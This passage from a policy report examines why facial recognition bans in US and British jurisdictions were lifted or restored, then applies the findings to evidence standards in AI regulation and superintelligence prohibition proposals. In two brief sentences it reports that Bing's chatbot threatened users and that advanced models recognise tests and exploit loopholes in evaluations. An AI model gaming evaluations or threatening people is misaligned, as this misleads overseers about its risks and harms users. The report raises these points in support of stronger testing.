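| Detroit, no ban | Three wrongful arrests | Not applicable | Violent crime, promises of better procedure | Nine searches in 2025 |
| Milwaukee, 2026 moratorium | Public trust, "national circumstances" | No local results | No decision yet | Officially stopped |
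| San Diego plate readers, ended 2026 | Misuse, fear of immigration agents | Police totals of arrests and solved cases | Lost public trust | Shut off |
| Chicago gunshot detection, ended 2024 | Unreliability, a police shooting | Two critical studies | The mayor's campaign promise | Shut off |

Officials cited a good test result as a reason to lift a restriction in only two places, South Wales and Essex. In both, the police force that judged the result also wanted to resume using facial recognition. Virginia's legislators wrote a federal test into the law that replaced their ban, but police demand, lobbying and two notorious crimes explain their change of mind better. In New Orleans, Baltimore, California and Vermont, test results played no reported part in ending or loosening the rules.

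### Steady progress, changing rules

If better software had been the main force behind policy, the rules should have loosened as the software improved. They moved both ways.

| Year | Looser rules | Stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020 | | San Francisco and many other cities ban the technology; Vermont and New York schools pause it; a court halts South Wales |
| 2021 | Vermont makes an exception | Virginia, Baltimore and several other cities impose bans |
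| 2022 | New Orleans and Virginia lift their bans; Baltimore's expires | |
| 2023 | California's ban expires; South Wales resumes | New York bans facial recognition in schools indefinitely |
| 2024 | San Francisco exempts police drones and cameras from its surveillance law | Detroit accepts rules that a court can enforce |
| 2025 | | New Orleans declines to legalize live scanning; Essex pauses |
| 2026 | Essex resumes | Milwaukee stops; Virginia's ban returns |

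The best algorithms kept improving throughout this period, mostly on difficult photographs. Steady improvement can't explain a wave of bans, a retreat and then a partial return, which counts against accuracy as the main cause. Better accuracy may still have pushed toward looser rules all along, while stronger forces pushed the other way.

### Whether any repealed ban has come back

No jurisdiction is known to have voted to reinstate a facial recognition ban after repealing it. The closest case is Virginia, where the ban returned in July 2026 without a new vote because legislators had given the replacement law an expiry date four years earlier.

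In 2025, the New Orleans council declined to add live scanning to what police could already do, and the permission it had granted in 2022 stayed in force. New York's education commissioner never let schools resume facial recognition, so her 2023 order extended an existing restriction rather than restoring a lifted one.

San Diego did end a police camera program for a second time in 2026, but its cameras read license plates.

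### Crime and lobbying in the retreat of 2022

In 2022, officials most often cited violent crime as their reason for loosening the rules. According to a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal that May, a surge in crime and increased lobbying by developers were threatening the bans. Homicide reports in New Orleans had risen 67 percent over two years, compared with the previous two.

In California, concern about theft stood in the way of making the body camera ban permanent. Jennifer Jones, a lawyer at the ACLU of Northern California, said news reports about retail theft and smash-and-grab robberies had caught lawmakers' attention and police were exploiting the fear. West Lafayette, Indiana, failed twice in six months to pass a ban. Its mayor, a former police officer, valued the technology in investigations. David Sanders, the councilman who had proposed the ban, thought concern about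 low police morale was "dominating people's reactions".

Crime explains the bans themselves less well. Killings rose sharply across the United States in 2020, yet many cities passed bans that year. According to Reuters, the Black Lives Matter protests gave momentum to the case against the software. The protests may have outweighed the fear of crime until they subsided. Killings fell in many cities in 2025, shortly before Milwaukee and San Diego restricted police tools. This timing fits the crime explanation, but neither Milwaukee's police nor the San Diego council members who changed their votes cited falling crime.

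Lobbying changed over the same years. San Francisco's ban met minimal local opposition, Fortune (2019) reported. Virginia approved its ban in 2021 through a process that limited what developers could contribute. Lashrecse Aird, who sponsored that ban, told Reuters that by 2022 the companies wanted a model for defeating bans across the country.

The industry's own account of the retreat from bans gives little credit to better software, although the industry had much to gain from arguing that improved accuracy had made the bans obsolete. The Security Industry Association's *U.S. States and Cities Rethinking Bans, Setting Rules for Law Enforcement Use* (2022) attributes the change to growing awareness of the unexpected consequences of sweeping bans. Its example is Portland, Oregon, where the mayor asked the public to help identify violent demonstrators four months after the city's ban took effect.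 It also praises a new Alabama law that forbids police to arrest anyone based on a match alone. That law addresses the fear of misidentification by restricting how police use matches, as Detroit did.

The effect of lobbying is still hard to separate from that of police demand, because companies spend money where police already want their products. Companies also don't always succeed. Biometrica offered Milwaukee free licenses, and the police turned them down after the public objected.

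### Secret searches and immigration enforcement

Several restrictions began because police had used facial recognition secretly. In New Orleans and Virginia, police had denied using it before records or reporters showed otherwise. In Milwaukee, commissioners learned that police were still running searches without the policy they had been working on. The software had not become worse in any of these places before officials turned against it.

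Such discoveries often take persistence. Wisconsin Examiner reported that the ACLU of Wisconsin waited five months for Milwaukee's records and threatened to sue before police replied that they did not track search requests in individual cases.

Disclosure does not always produce a ban. San Francisco's supervisors did not tighten their law after police admitted breaking it, and Detroit, where searches had run for nearly two years without a policy, responded by writing one. Disclosure seems to matter most when officials are still undecided and learn that police have misled them or acted without them.

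Federal immigration enforcement became a major cause only in 2025, so it helps explain why New Orleans refused to expand its program and why opposition grew elsewhere, but not why cities passed bans between 2019 and 2021. Better accuracy would have strengthened the objection to using facial recognition for immigration enforcement.

In Milwaukee, testimony about the immigration crackdown and the news of continuing searches came on the same evening, so nobody can tell which weighed more with the chief. The disputes over plate readers separate the two causes better. New Bedford's cameras were turned off after a police officer allegedly tracked her former girlfriend. Providence's council voted for a ban without a reported local scandal of that kind, and the ban's sponsors cited immigration agents. Either cause alone can apparently turn a council against a surveillance tool.

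### Who decides, and what happens if nobody does

Cities have passed most of the outright bans, partly because they have fewer alternatives. In Techdirt's *Somerville, Massachusetts Becomes The Second US City To Ban Facial Recognition Tech* (2019), Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts explained why the group asked the state for a moratorium and cities for bans: "State governments have the capacity to regulate, whereas local governments really don't."

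State restrictions were more likely than city bans to include terms for how they could end. California's ban had an expiry date, New York's moratorium required a study, and Vermont's was to last until the legislature decided otherwise. Baltimore's ban, unusually for a city, had a sunset clause.

In several cases these clauses, written years earlier, mattered more than anything officials had since learned about the software. Bans ended in Baltimore and California, Virginia's ban returned, and New York's moratorium continued, all because officials had not acted by the date set in each law.

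Police forces could act faster than legislatures because they needed no vote. Police in South Wales, Essex and Milwaukee each decided to stop using facial recognition, although South Wales did so under pressure from a court ruling. The two British forces also decided when to resume.

### Vermont's exception

Vermont loosened its moratorium after a few months to help police investigate child sexual exploitation, not because the software had improved. The state had paused police use of facial recognition in October 2020. In February 2021, Attorney General TJ Donovan asked lawmakers to allow it in child sexual exploitation cases (VTDigger, 2021). Detective Matthew Raymond, who led the state's task force on internet crimes against children, said investigators had relied on the technology for years before the moratorium.

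He also cited workload, since police who seize a suspect's devices may have to look through millions of images by hand. The Senate Judiciary Committee voted 5–0 for the exception in April, according to VTDigger (2021), and the legislature passed the bill in May, the trade magazine SDM reported.

The software was essentially what the legislature had paused the year before, but the use was much narrower. Searching a seized computer does not involve scanning people on the street. A false match there may only mean that a detective looks at one more picture, while a false match in a search for an unknown suspect can lead to an arrest. Limiting the purpose therefore weakened objections to the tool's errors and to how widely police could use it.

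Madison's council passed a similarly limited ban 17–2 after a divisive debate, letting police keep using the technology in human trafficking investigations, according to The Daily Cardinal's *Madison City Council passes ban on facial recognition technology* (2020).

### What moves individual opinion

Survey researchers can ask about accuracy, purpose and trust separately, which a council vote does not allow. The strongest survey evidence for accuracy as a factor comes from 2019, the year of the first bans, when Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel surveyed 6,633 people online in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States (*Between security and convenience*, 2021). According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of such research, acceptance ranged from 38 percent in Germany to 67 percent in China, and was 50 percent in the United States.

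In all four countries, people who considered facial recognition more reliable than other ways of identifying someone were more likely to accept it. With other characteristics held constant, their odds of accepting it were 1.83 times as high in Germany and 2.70 times as high in the United States. If 40 percent of Americans who did not think it more reliable accepted it, then at the US ratio about 64 percent of those who thought it more reliable would accept it.

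In every country surveyed, people who expected facial recognition to lead to privacy violations or discrimination were less accepting of it. Most respondents also expected it to increase surveillance, but in the United States and Britain that expectation made no significant difference to acceptance. This fits poorly with the view that people object most to mass tracking.

But the question was about facial recognition in general, which includes unlocking a phone. The respondents were also volunteers who earned rewards for taking part, and people may judge a technology reliable because they like it.

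In a US survey reported by Security Magazine, support for police using facial recognition to find suspects rose with the accuracy stated in the question. Respondents could take that accuracy as fact, but a council has to decide whether to believe the figure it hears.

Purpose also makes a large difference to public support. Ritchie, Cartledge and colleagues (2021), in *Public attitudes towards the use of automatic facial recognition technology*, questioned more than 3,000 people in Britain, Australia and the United States and found that support depended greatly on who used the technology and what for. They cite a survey of Londoners in which 81 to 83 percent supported live scanning for serious crimes, 55 percent for minor crimes and fewer than half for nuisance behavior. Every question concerned the same city and police force, so purpose alone moved support by more than 25 points.

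Bradford, Yesberg and colleagues (2020), in *Live facial recognition*, studied the reasons for the Londoners' answers. Just under 60 percent of the 1,092 people interviewed found live scanning acceptable, according to LSE's *Support for increased police powers depends on public trust* (2020). Concern about privacy was the main factor, but people who believed police would use their power properly seemed to worry less. Because the researchers questioned people only once, they could not show that gaining someone's trust would also gain their support.

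Repeated surveys come closer to testing whether better software changes public opinion. Kay Ritchie and Katie Gray, writing for the University of Reading, compared a 2020 survey of 1,107 people across the United Kingdom with a January 2026 survey of 1,001 people in England and Wales. The share comfortable with police using the software to look for people on watchlists barely changed, from 79 percent to almost 80, but the share who trusted police to use it responsibly fell from 63 percent to about 55. Sampling error would rarely produce a drop that large, although the two surveys covered slightly different areas.

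Six years of better algorithms therefore did not make the British public more comfortable, possibly because few people knew about the improvement. Ritchie and Gray say that public awareness of accuracy is often out of date, and only about 10 percent of respondents were confident that they knew a lot about how police use the technology.

Morning Consult (2025) found that support for facial recognition software in general rose from 42 percent of American registered voters in June 2019 to 48 percent in August 2025, in surveys of roughly 2,000 people each. Support rose most among Republicans, white voters, young people and those from richer households. If shrinking racial gaps in the software's accuracy had caused the rise, support should have grown at least as much among Black voters as among white voters.

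In one experiment, opinion moved against police facial recognition without any new accuracy data. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,173 Americans to discuss one of three policies, including live facial recognition by police. Participants read a neutral description, rated the policy on a seven-point scale, and then discussed it in writing in groups of three. By the end, the average rating of facial recognition had moved 0.34 points toward opposition.

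The study mainly tested whether a chatbot that asked reflective questions improved the discussions. Opinion moved in the same direction whether participants had used the chatbot, reflected alone or watched an unrelated video. The shift was small, and because everyone took part in a discussion, the study cannot show whether talking caused it. One participant accepted that scanning had advantages but called it "too wide a dragnet" and preferred searches backed by warrants.

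Police facial recognition generally has more support in polls than at public hearings. Nearly half of American voters approve of it, yet all 29 people who testified in Milwaukee in April 2025 opposed the police plan. Officials hear mostly from residents who write, testify or sue, so a council may never learn of a modest change in average opinion.

### Why organizations abandon algorithms

Research on other kinds of software also finds that errors are only part of the reason organizations stop using it. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied 40 systems that critics wanted stopped, including hiring tools, chatbots, welfare formulas and police software. Organizations had abandoned 24 of them. The researchers built a timeline of each case from news reports, court records and other public documents, then looked for common stages and for differences between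 quick and slow outcomes.

Many campaigns began when the public discovered that a system existed or caused harm. Critics then gathered evidence, publicized it and pressed the system's owner for a response. Systems used on people who did not know about them, as in policing, lasted longer than consumer products, whose users could see the faults. In New Orleans, Virginia and Milwaukee, disputes likewise began or intensified when the public learned of hidden police searches.

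Johnson and colleagues found that large independent audits were highly effective at ending a system's use. Many organizations cited *Gender Shades* when they later paused selling or using facial recognition. But critics also objected that better accuracy would make facial recognition a more effective surveillance tool, which could still violate civil rights.

The study covers only systems that already had critics, so it can show how a bad audit helps end a system but not how often a good audit keeps one in use. The researchers also chose cases with plenty of public documentation, so the 24 abandoned systems don't show how often campaigns succeed.

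When police in one place abandon a tool, it rarely disappears elsewhere. A month after Los Angeles police dropped the crime prediction software PredPol, its maker renamed itself Geolitica. SoundThinking, the company behind Chicago's gunshot detectors, later acquired some of Geolitica's technology.

### What the comparison cannot show

US governments passed about two dozen laws restricting facial recognition from 2019 through 2021. The cases compared here include only a few of them, which drew press coverage, lawsuits or attempts at repeal. A council that quietly kept its ban after reading the latest test scores, or quietly decided the scores were good enough, would probably not appear here.

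Officials may also have motives they do not state. Johnson and colleagues note the same problem with companies, which may drop a product for financial reasons and say little about those reasons. A legislator who has privately come to trust the software may still prefer to talk about murder rather than accuracy.

In 2022, high crime, organized lobbying and better test scores coincided. There was no case in which only the accuracy evidence changed. None of the American councils had a test of its own police force's searches, so the cases mostly show how officials responded to national news about accuracy. Proof that local searches were reliable might have persuaded more of them.

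### The best case for accuracy

Accuracy may have mattered more than officials' statements suggest. The 2022 Reuters report said that recent studies had "eased lawmakers' reservations", although it quoted no lawmaker who said so. It cited progress in NIST's tests and a Department of Homeland Security study that found little variation by skin tone or gender. But another federal agency reported in the same month that major products disproportionately failed to match African Americans.

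On this view, crime gave officials the motive to repeal bans, and better software made repeal easier to defend because complaints about errors had lost some of their force by 2022. Legislators would then have talked about crime rather than accuracy, because people seldom mention an objection that no longer troubles them.

Several facts are consistent with the view that better accuracy evidence helps end bans. New city bans stopped after 2021. Sponsors of the restrictions in New Orleans, Virginia, Baltimore and California had all complained about errors, and all four restrictions ended, at least for a time. San Francisco did not cite misidentification in its findings, and its ban still stands. People who consider the software reliable are more willing to accept it. British surveys suggest that many people have not heard that accuracy has improved, so the evidence may need more time to have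 an effect.

However, the bans in Baltimore and California had sunset clauses and would have expired whatever their grounds, which weakens the comparison with San Francisco. The larger difficulty is that officials in several places supported keeping police technology after poor results or admitted errors. New Orleans kept its searches, Detroit extended its contract, British police kept using their national database and most of Chicago's council wanted to keep the gunshot detectors. If doubts about accuracy had stood in the way of these technologies, proof of poor performance should have stopped them.

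Essex Police are the exception, because they switched off their facial recognition cameras after a study found bias. They had the same legal duty to consider discrimination that the Court of Appeal had enforced against South Wales Police five years earlier.

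## What the cases imply for the use of evaluation evidence in AI governance

Officials in these cases seldom waited for evidence before restricting a police technology or allowing it again, and new test results seldom changed their decisions. This matters to the debate about how much evidence governments should have before they regulate AI, because much of that debate assumes that policy will follow the evidence.

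### How much evidence to demand

The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks comes slowly. Governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. In July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), a United Nations panel that Bengio co-chairs also warned that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act.

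Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and sixteen co-authors argued in a 2024 article that if policymakers pursue the strongest measures, or "highly committal policy", the evidence for the risks behind them should meet "a high evidentiary standard". In the meantime, they called for testing, incident reports and monitoring to produce the evidence that later policy needs.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard can stop that evidence from ever appearing. They point to tobacco and fossil fuels, where industries called for more research to delay regulation. A cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence".

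Casper and colleagues also argue that the existing evidence favors AI companies, which choose what to disclose and fund much of the research. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Casper and colleagues say the 2024 article did not disclose that five of its authors had company ties, though a later note acknowledged unlisted affiliations. Such ties are a reason to examine the article's argument closely, but they do not make it wrong.

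Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with an AI system, from process regulation, which limits how they do it, for instance by making them register a model or report incidents. A lack of evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, which produce the missing evidence and usually cost companies little. The paper lists fifteen such rules.

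New Orleans and Virginia both tried process regulation by ordering police to report on their facial recognition searches. New Orleans got figures that embarrassed the technology's supporters. In Virginia, the three departments that admitted using the software had reported nothing, and the law set no penalty for failing to report. A reporting rule may therefore produce no evidence unless somebody enforces it. Casper and colleagues partly anticipate this problem by proposing to open companies' safety documents to the public and let courts compare them.

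Process rules can also restrict a technology more than their supporters expect. Detroit police say stricter procedures cut their facial recognition searches from about 100 a year to nine.

Governments can also prepare for failures that nobody can predict. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) describes a proposal to reduce society's vulnerabilities and limit how far harm spreads, instead of relying on estimates of how likely each harm is. Detroit's rules take this approach by requiring detectives to have other evidence against a suspect, however good the software is.

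### When more research prolongs a dispute

An older line of research gives reason to doubt that more evidence settles such conflicts. Sarewitz (2004), in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, observed that as research on climate change, nuclear waste and genetically modified crops grew, political conflict often grew with it. He attributes this to the complexity of nature rather than to bad science. Different disciplines produce different valid findings, and each side can choose those that suit its values.

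Sarewitz's main example is the 2000 presidential election in Florida, where the seemingly technical task of counting votes depended on disputed judgments about which ballots were valid. More than 175,000 ballots had gone uncounted, over 300 times George W. Bush's certified lead of 537 votes. A newspaper's unofficial recount found that either candidate could have won, depending on the criteria for a valid vote. The legal and political process ended the dispute in 36 days, and he doubts that a team of experts could have done so as quickly or with as much public acceptance.

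Sarewitz cites several earlier works, including David Collingridge and Colin Reeve's 1986 book *Science Speaks to Power*, for the view that facts cannot overcome a conflict of values and may reinforce it. He also cites the book's argument that people readily treat a finding as certain when little depends on it, but that high stakes lead more experts and interest groups to examine it and find more reasons for doubt. Similarly, both critics and defenders of facial recognition cited the 2019 NIST report on demographic gaps.

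In many European countries, most people surveyed said they would not buy genetically modified food even if it were safe, cheaper and better for the environment. World Trade Organization rules let countries restrict it only on the basis of scientific risk, so these objections had no place in the official debate. A city council that asked only whether facial recognition was accurate would also exclude Milwaukee's opponents of government tracking. Issues in Science and Technology's *Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics* adds that scientific debates often admit only credentialed experts.

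Evidence can narrow a dispute without ending it. Sarewitz accepts that research can reduce uncertainty when a problem is well bounded. The Court of Appeal gave South Wales Police such a problem, and a laboratory test resolved much of it. In the wider dispute, better test results have narrowed criticism of the software's accuracy to poor footage, careless examiners and unequal false match rates.

Sarewitz argues that politicians should settle the conflict of values first and then use science to monitor the policy they choose. That order is hard to follow when the value judgment depends on facts. New York's education commissioner could not weigh the intrusion of school cameras against their benefits without knowing whether they prevented violence, and the state's study had not established whether they did.

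### Four uses of evidence

Evidence can do four different jobs in a rule about technology, and each can fail in its own way.

| Use of evidence | Case | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for a pause | Essex Police stopped live scanning after a study found bias | Somebody who keeps testing and has a duty to respond |
| Condition for lifting a pause | South Wales Police resumed after a laboratory test | Agreement in advance on what result is good enough |
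| Limit on permitted use | Virginia allowed only software with a 98 percent hit rate | A number that measures the error people fear |
| Check after the fact | New Orleans police had to report what their searches achieved | A consequence if the results are bad |

Developers and governments already use evidence about advanced AI in some of these ways. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. Some companies make "if-then" commitments, which name a dangerous capability and the precautions the company will take if that capability is found. People who disagree about when a danger will appear can still agree on what to do if it does.

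In 2026 the US government made testing a condition for the wider release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model. *AISN #77* reports that OpenAI at first limited the model to "trusted partners" at the government's request, to allow time to assess its capabilities (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The public got access on July 9. Such a delay works as a safeguard only if officials have decided beforehand which findings would prolong it.

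### What a rule should specify

A law that relies on a test should state which objection the test addresses. It might say that the test measures false matches by race and does not address tracking or consent. Otherwise opponents of tracking have a reason to argue about error rates, because the law's requirements are based on them. They will still oppose the technology when error rates improve, and supporters will accuse them of changing their argument.

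Besides setting a minimum hit rate, the law should limit false matches for each demographic group at the database size police use. Proving that errors are rare takes many trials. If a system makes no errors in n independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. To show that fewer than one in 1,000 searches for Black women produces a false match, testers would need about 3,000 such searches with no false matches.

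The same formula applies to the Essex police cameras, which reportedly scanned 353,000 faces without a false match. Even if police noticed every error, the true error rate could be as high as one in 118,000. The total also doesn't show the error rate for any single group.

Tests should take place under field conditions. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release tests do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. Facial recognition has this problem because street footage is lower in quality than a mugshot. Advanced AI models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

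A complete ban prevents field tests in the place that adopts it. Lawmakers who want local evidence could allow a small trial with a fixed end date. Opponents who object to police use of the technology itself may reasonably refuse a trial, but then they should not make local results a condition for ending the ban.

Testers should not depend on a favorable result. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions that Casper and colleagues reviewed fully required AI developers to have their most advanced systems independently assessed, though China, the European Union and South Korea had partial requirements. A published assessment should disclose who paid for it, how much access the testers had and whether they were free to report bad results. Governments could also protect outside researchers, since many developers' terms of service let them ban people who probe a model's safeguards.

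Once a technology is in use, its operators should publish the results. For police facial recognition, these should include the number of searches, wrong candidates, arrests and solved cases, and police should face a penalty for failing to report them. In the same review, only the European Union fully required AI developers to report how their systems performed after release.

Finally, the rule should specify who judges the evidence, by what deadline, and what happens if nobody acts. British police forces judged the tests of their own cameras and then switched them back on. Baltimore's ban ended without a study, and New York's moratorium continued because its study was late. Requiring evidence favors whichever policy applies while people wait for it, so lawmakers favor one side when they set the default.

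### A prohibition with two conditions

The Statement on Superintelligence leaves most of these details open. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, released it on October 22, 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until both scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. More than 30,000 people, including the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, signed within days, according to Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence*.

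The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), says "most" tasks. A system could outperform people on most tasks well before it outperformed them on nearly all, so the wording affects when the prohibition would apply.

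The scientific condition concerns efficacy, meaning whether developers can build superintelligence that works as intended and stays under control. The public condition concerns legitimacy. Scientists could agree that a system was controllable while most people still refused it, because some of the harms the statement lists, such as economic obsolescence and lost freedoms, could come from a system that did exactly what its owners wanted. One signatory argues in *The perpetual technological cage* that, without a global consensus, everyone would share the risks of superintelligence but not the benefits.

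The public might also want superintelligence for the cures it could bring while researchers still had no reliable way to control it. In the police cases, political support and performance were mismatched in both directions. San Diego's council shut off plate readers that even opponents considered useful, and most of Chicago's council wanted to keep gunshot detectors after poor results.

The wording also makes both conditions necessary but does not say that meeting them would be enough, so nobody would have to lift the prohibition even if scientists and the public agreed.

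The institute's own poll mainly supports the scientific condition. In that poll, 64 percent of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. This does not show how many would consent once scientists did agree. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His claim goes beyond the reported result that 5 percent supported the current unregulated development, because a person can want regulation and still want their country to build superintelligence first.

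### Objections to the statement

*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a post by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the statement counterproductive and said that any concrete version "would not feel nice to sign". Ball objects that people can agree on the statement because it leaves out how the prohibition would work. What happened to the Baltimore and New York moratoria shows how much such details matter.

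The proposal is a moratorium because it has conditions for ending, but even its signatories describe it in different ways. The AI researcher Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban.

The statement also does not specify who would declare a scientific consensus. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes a leading role for NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. But Casper and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organizations with the most papers at that conference in 2023. All three would be subject to the resulting rules. Public support is also hard to measure, because people who testify at hearings can hold very different views from people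 who answer polls, as they did over facial recognition.

Scientific consensus may also never come. Scientists would have to agree on a prediction about a system that nobody has built, and they could not run thousands of trials if a single failure might be catastrophic. Sarewitz's account of high stakes suggests that experts would disagree more as the decision approached. The moratorium could then amount to a permanent ban.

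Supporters can answer that developers should have to show such a dangerous technology is safe. Casper and colleagues argue that demands for proof delay regulation, but this one would delay the technology. Whether that is better depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much people would lose by waiting.

Other critics reject the prohibition itself, which Mindplex's article calls futile and potentially dangerous. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, Ball and Tegmark have debated whether regulation or legal liability would be better and what could go wrong if only one country banned superintelligence.

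Tegmark writes in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* that he invited the chief executives of all the leading US AI developers to sign the statement, and none signed. Their companies hold much of the evidence scientists would need to reach a consensus, so meeting the statement's condition of scientific consensus depends on independent access to their systems.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much more concrete proposal, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Their summary sets no condition for lifting the ban on superintelligence, and *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes it as permanent. The bill would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. It therefore names who would decide, but does not make scientific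 consensus or public support a condition. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.
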